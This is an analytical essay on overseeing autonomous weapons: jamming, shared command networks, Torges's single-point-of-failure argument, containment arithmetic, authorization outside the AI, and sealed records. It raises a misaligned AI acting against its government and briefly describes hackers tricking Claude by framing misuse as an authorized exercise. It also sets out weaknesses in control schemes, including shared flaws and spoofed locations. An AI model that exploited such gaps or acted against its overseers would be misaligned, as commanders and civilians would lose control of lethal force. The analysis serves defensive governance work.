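In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific rules in a draft defense bill, which would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize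 uses" of the technology. However, operators who rely on a radio signal to end an attack may be unable to do so if the enemy is jamming it.

### Jamming in Ukraine

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a critical weakness of today's drones, ground robots and robot boats is that they rely on a continuous link to a person who steers them, finds the target and fires. If jamming, hills or distance cut the link, most of them crash or drift off course. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so jamming threatens much of each army's firepower.

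The obvious remedy for jamming is to let the drone complete the attack on its own. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometers an hour and the enemy jams the last kilometer before the target. The drone is out of contact for 36 seconds. Software that steers it to the vehicle the pilot has already chosen can complete the attack, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous under the US directive. But the pilot can't call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle during that time.

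If the enemy jams the last five kilometers instead, the drone is cut off from its operator for three minutes. The vehicle may drive away in that time, in which case the drone has to search for it or choose another target. Better jamming therefore pushes an army to leave more of the targeting decision to the drone, whatever its commanders think about autonomous weapons in principle.

It is hard to tell how far this has gone. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself. Somewhat inconsistently, the same paper also describes Russia as already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that Russia's widely used Lancet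 drone reportedly has AI targeting. They add that such weapons may switch between attacks a person authorizes and attacks the AI carries out. Someone examining the wreckage might not be able to tell which had happened.

Onboard autonomy does have a security benefit. An enemy cannot use radio to take over a drone that ignores radio signals, and would instead have to corrupt its software before launch. US commanders did not want destruct links on their nuclear missiles for roughly the same reason. However, the drone's owner cannot recall it either.

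Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed to operate drones. A typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who approves the attack. An army that wants to launch thousands of drones at once will run out of crews long before drones.

### One network for many weapons

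The software that coordinates drones may matter more than the software inside them. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types, and manages them with a system called Delta. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now keeps drones out of each other's way, helps tell friend from foe, and streams live video with AI analysis. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in a single network, and contrasted it with fragmented American systems.

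CSIS wants the United States to build its own common software layer, so that an Army drone could, for example, direct a Navy weapon that is closer to the target. The think tank expects such software eventually to make decisions all the way from detecting a target to striking it, so it wants Directive 3000.09 to treat the coordinating software as a weapon too. This is sensible, because if one program assigns targets to a hundred simple drones, a review of the drones alone would not cover the program that decides whom to attack.

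The Pentagon also plans to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for this Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. A November 30 memo sets a goal of initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

A single headquarters does not require a single computer network, since one commander could direct ten separate systems, each with its own software and codes. But a headquarters with authority over all the services will find it easier to buy one system for everyone, and there are good reasons to do so, including lower cost and faster cooperation.

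### Torges on obedient machines

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that automation could remove a safeguard that militaries have always had, the judgment of the people who carry out orders. An army turns a general order into many specific ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes instructions to steer a ship, prepare a landing craft and fire at a particular bunker. The army works because people at each level obey, but they also have a little room to question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is clearly illegal.

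That room for judgment shrinks when obedient machines replace people. The change begins at the lowest level, where aircraft like the US Air Force's planned drone wingmen take the place of pilots who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order to suppress air defenses and divides the work among a swarm. Torges sees no reason in principle why this has to stop before one person commands a fully automated force. A corrupted order from the top would then reach every weapon without resistance. The danger rises well before that point, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

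Torges names three ways in which someone or something could exploit this. A foreign enemy might hack the system, an insider might use it to stage a coup, or the AI might itself be misaligned and act against its government. He draws his remedies from nuclear command, which also puts enormous force in a few hands:

- Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic codes and on protecting the systems that carry orders.
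- Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids a weakness that all of them share.
- Soundness of command is a check on the order itself. More than one party may have to approve the use of force, or those who receive the order may refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Integrity of command does not protect against a coup led by the legitimate commander, because that commander's orders are genuine. Soundness of command is the safeguard meant to prevent such a coup, and Torges expects commanders to resist it because it limits them, while the other two safeguards protect their control. This seems right, since the military has its own reasons to pay for better encryption but much less reason to build a weapon that its chief can't use alone. Pressure for such a weapon would probably have to come from a legislature.

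### Whether people would refuse

Torges's argument assumes that human refusal limits the damage from a corrupted order today. Current staffing gives this some support. If each drone needs three to six people, an order to launch 1,000 drones involves 3,000 to 6,000. An enemy or a plotter would find it hard to deceive, bribe or frighten so many, and some of them would reveal the attempt.

Many people are not necessarily many independent checks, however. Suppose that an order passes through five levels of command, and that at each level there is a 20% chance that someone stops it. If the five decide independently, the chance that the order gets through is

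0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. But if all five read the same false intelligence report and believe it, the order will almost certainly get through.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how this can happen without any enemy interference. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers.

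Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because AI calculates probabilities and cannot judge what a person intends. He also thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions between his sources. His story supports the second point better than the first, because it describes a failure of human judgment. That failure was an honest mistake, not a corrupted order, but an intruder who altered a shared battlefield map would be trying to produce the same mistaken agreement among the people who rely on it.

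People have stopped errors when they had time and another way to check, as F-35 squadrons did when the maintenance software rejected sound parts. AI may leave less time for such checks. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI could choose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

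This evidence does not measure how often soldiers refuse a bad order, but it does suggest that refusal protects better against a coup than against a hack. Soldiers told to seize their own parliament know what they are doing, while a drone crew given false coordinates for an enemy depot sees a routine mission. Torges's warning about obedient machines is therefore more persuasive when applied to an insider who wants to turn the force on his own country than to a foreign hacker, whom the crews might never have noticed.

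Machines could also be built to refuse orders. A government might, for instance, program drones not to fire inside its own capital. But whoever controls the software can remove the rule, and an enemy could exploit it by making the drones register a false location there. After its dispute with Anthropic and the June memorandum, the Pentagon would presumably accept only refusals the government itself had chosen.

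### One control center or ten

An invented example shows what containment can achieve. Suppose that one center controls 1,000 autonomous weapons and has a 1% chance each year that an intruder takes it over and gains control of all of them. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

weapons a year. Now divide the weapons among ten centers that control 100 each, with the same 1% chance for each center. The expected loss is

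10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10

weapons a year, exactly as before. The chance that an intruder takes over at least one center rises to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6%. But the chance of losing all ten centers in the same year, if they are truly independent, is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Even losing five or more has a chance of only about one in 41 million.

Dividing control therefore makes a small disaster more likely but a total one almost impossible. This is usually a good tradeoff for a military. An intruder who took over 100 weapons could do terrible harm, but the owner could respond with the other 900, whereas control of all 1,000 might let the intruder win a war or overthrow a government.

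If, for example, harm grows with the square of the number of weapons lost, then losing 1,000 is 100 times as bad as losing 100, and the single center causes about nine times as much expected harm as the ten. Smaller centers might have weaker defenses, but the ten would still cause less expected harm as long as each one's yearly chance of compromise stayed below about 6.4%.

The result depends on the centers being independent. If all ten run the same software, an intruder who finds a flaw may be able to take over every center at once. Suppose each center still has a 1% chance of compromise a year, but about half of this comes from a flaw they share. The chance of losing all ten is then about 0.5% a year, so having ten centers instead of one only halves the risk of losing everything.

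| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing any weapons | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One center | 10 weapons | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent centers | 10 weapons | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Ten centers, half the risk from a shared flaw | 10 weapons | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Ten centers, all the risk from a shared flaw | 10 weapons | 1% | 1% |

If the whole risk comes from the shared flaw, ten centers are no safer than one. Their owner has paid for ten buildings and staffs but still has a single point of failure. The expected loss is the same in every row, so a planner who looked only at the average would not see how a shared flaw changes the risk.

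Real centers would share more than software. They might use the same AI model, the same cryptography, the same repair contractor, or a common data layer like the one the Army has chosen for its new command network. Using different products at each center reduces the overlap, but it is expensive, and programmers at different companies can make the same mistake. Different products also make it harder to get the benefits the military hopes to gain from a common system. An Army drone can direct a Navy weapon only if the two are connected in some way, and an intruder might use that connection.

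A cheaper measure is to limit what each center can order. If a center could release only 20 weapons an hour without approval from a second center, an intruder would need five hours to use all 100, and someone might notice before then. The limit would also slow a legitimate commander under attack, and an attacker who knew about it could send more missiles than 20 weapons an hour could stop.

### Authorization outside the AI model

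Burak Oktenli, who studies how to govern authority in autonomous systems, has proposed a mechanism that would apply to each weapon. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides nothing to ensure it. If a weapon acts by default while a person only watches, it may finish acting before the person can intervene. The commander is then responsible for a decision they never made.

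Oktenli would put the power to authorize an action in a separate mechanism outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control. Suppose that a drone waiting over a town finds what seems to be a missile launcher next to a power station:

1. The AI proposes to attack the launcher.
2. The separate mechanism checks what authority the commander has given for a target of this kind.
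3. Because the attack might harm civilians, the mechanism holds it for a limited time and asks a person to approve it.
4. If no approval arrives in time, the drone abandons the attack.

The drone would not need approval for low-stakes actions such as moving or collecting more sensor data. Oktenli bases the drone's freedom on what each action could damage, rather than using one setting for the whole weapon.

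The strongest reason for keeping the check outside the model is that people can persuade a model to do things it would otherwise refuse. The hackers who used Claude in 2025 convinced it that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. Such a story would have no effect on a separate mechanism that only checks for a valid authorization. That mechanism could also be a program small enough to test thoroughly or prove correct.

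The mechanism still needs accurate information about the weapon's target. If it relies on the AI's description, and the AI misidentifies the power station as a barracks, the mechanism may apply the wrong rule. It would need its own map or sensor to catch the error. Oktenli also warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, but his proposal does less to address this risk. Repositioning one drone is low-stakes, but repositioning 500 of them around a border town could start a war.

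The main objection is that an enemy could disarm the force by blocking the approvals. Oktenli's article does not discuss this. The same problem affects the exported weapons Zittrain describes, which expire without a renewal signal. It is more serious here because jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine, the kind of war for which armies are buying these drones.

Suppose a commander sends 100 drones against targets that require approval and the enemy jams 40 of them. If the drones hold fire by default, those 40 attacks fail. If they attack by default, all 40 go ahead, and if the AI is wrong about 5% of its targets, two drones hit the wrong thing. Many commanders would accept that in an attack on a remote airfield, but fewer should accept it beside a school. Tying the default to the target, as Oktenli does, is therefore better than any single rule, but it also gives an enemy a reason to park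 its launchers next to schools and jam the approvals.

A commander can avoid much of the problem by giving authorization before launch. An order might allow a drone to attack any radar vehicle inside a five-kilometer square during the next 30 minutes. The drone then needs no signal as long as it stays within those limits, so jamming the approvals would have no effect. The directive's rule about time and area already supports this approach. But the commander gives up the chance to change the order during those 30 minutes, and an enemy could still try to deceive the drone about its location.

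Inaction can also be dangerous. A ship that faces a salvo of missiles has seconds to shoot them down, and the crew may die if a defensive gun waits for approval and doesn't fire when none comes. The directive doesn't require its extra senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks. A sensible mechanism for these weapons would let them fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, and let a person stop them.

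The objection is therefore decisive against requiring live approval for every attack, but much weaker against Oktenli's idea of enforcing the commander's limits through a mechanism outside the AI. That mechanism would help most against an AI that misbehaves or that an enemy has deceived. It offers no protection from a corrupt commander, because it enforces whatever limits the commander sets. If every weapon used the same mechanism, a flaw in it would be another shared weakness.

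### Sealed records of human control

Some oversight can take place after an attack. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed sealed local records of human control over weapons. The military would keep evidence that a person had decided to attack, and investigators could examine it later. Outsiders would not need a live connection to the weapon, so the records would not give an intruder a new way to command it.

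A seal could be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from the whole record. Changing a single frame of video produces a different fingerprint. The military could give inspectors the fingerprint on the day of the attack and keep the record itself secret. If a dispute arose a year later, the military would hand over the record, and the inspectors would recalculate the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered the record. Numbering the records in order would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing one.

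The Senate committee's draft would create some of the records needed for this. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and would require central collection of reports on failures and near misses. The association's article mentions no seal and no outside inspectors, so the Pentagon might be the only one able to check the records.

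Records work best for weapons that a person controls throughout, because everything the operator saw and did can be stored at the operator's station. If jamming cuts off a drone, the station's record ends when the link does, and the drone's own record may be destroyed when it hits the target. Investigators would then know what the commander authorized before launch, but perhaps not why the drone chose its target. A recorder that survives the explosion would help, but it would add weight and cost to a weapon that armies buy because it is cheap.

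A sealed record also cannot stop an attack in progress. It may deter an officer who expects to face a court-martial, and it can help an army find out how an intruder got in, which South Korea's military struggled to do after it was hacked in 2016. It would do little to deter a foreign hacker beyond the reach of any court, and it would not deter someone using the weapons to seize power, because that person would expect to control the investigation.
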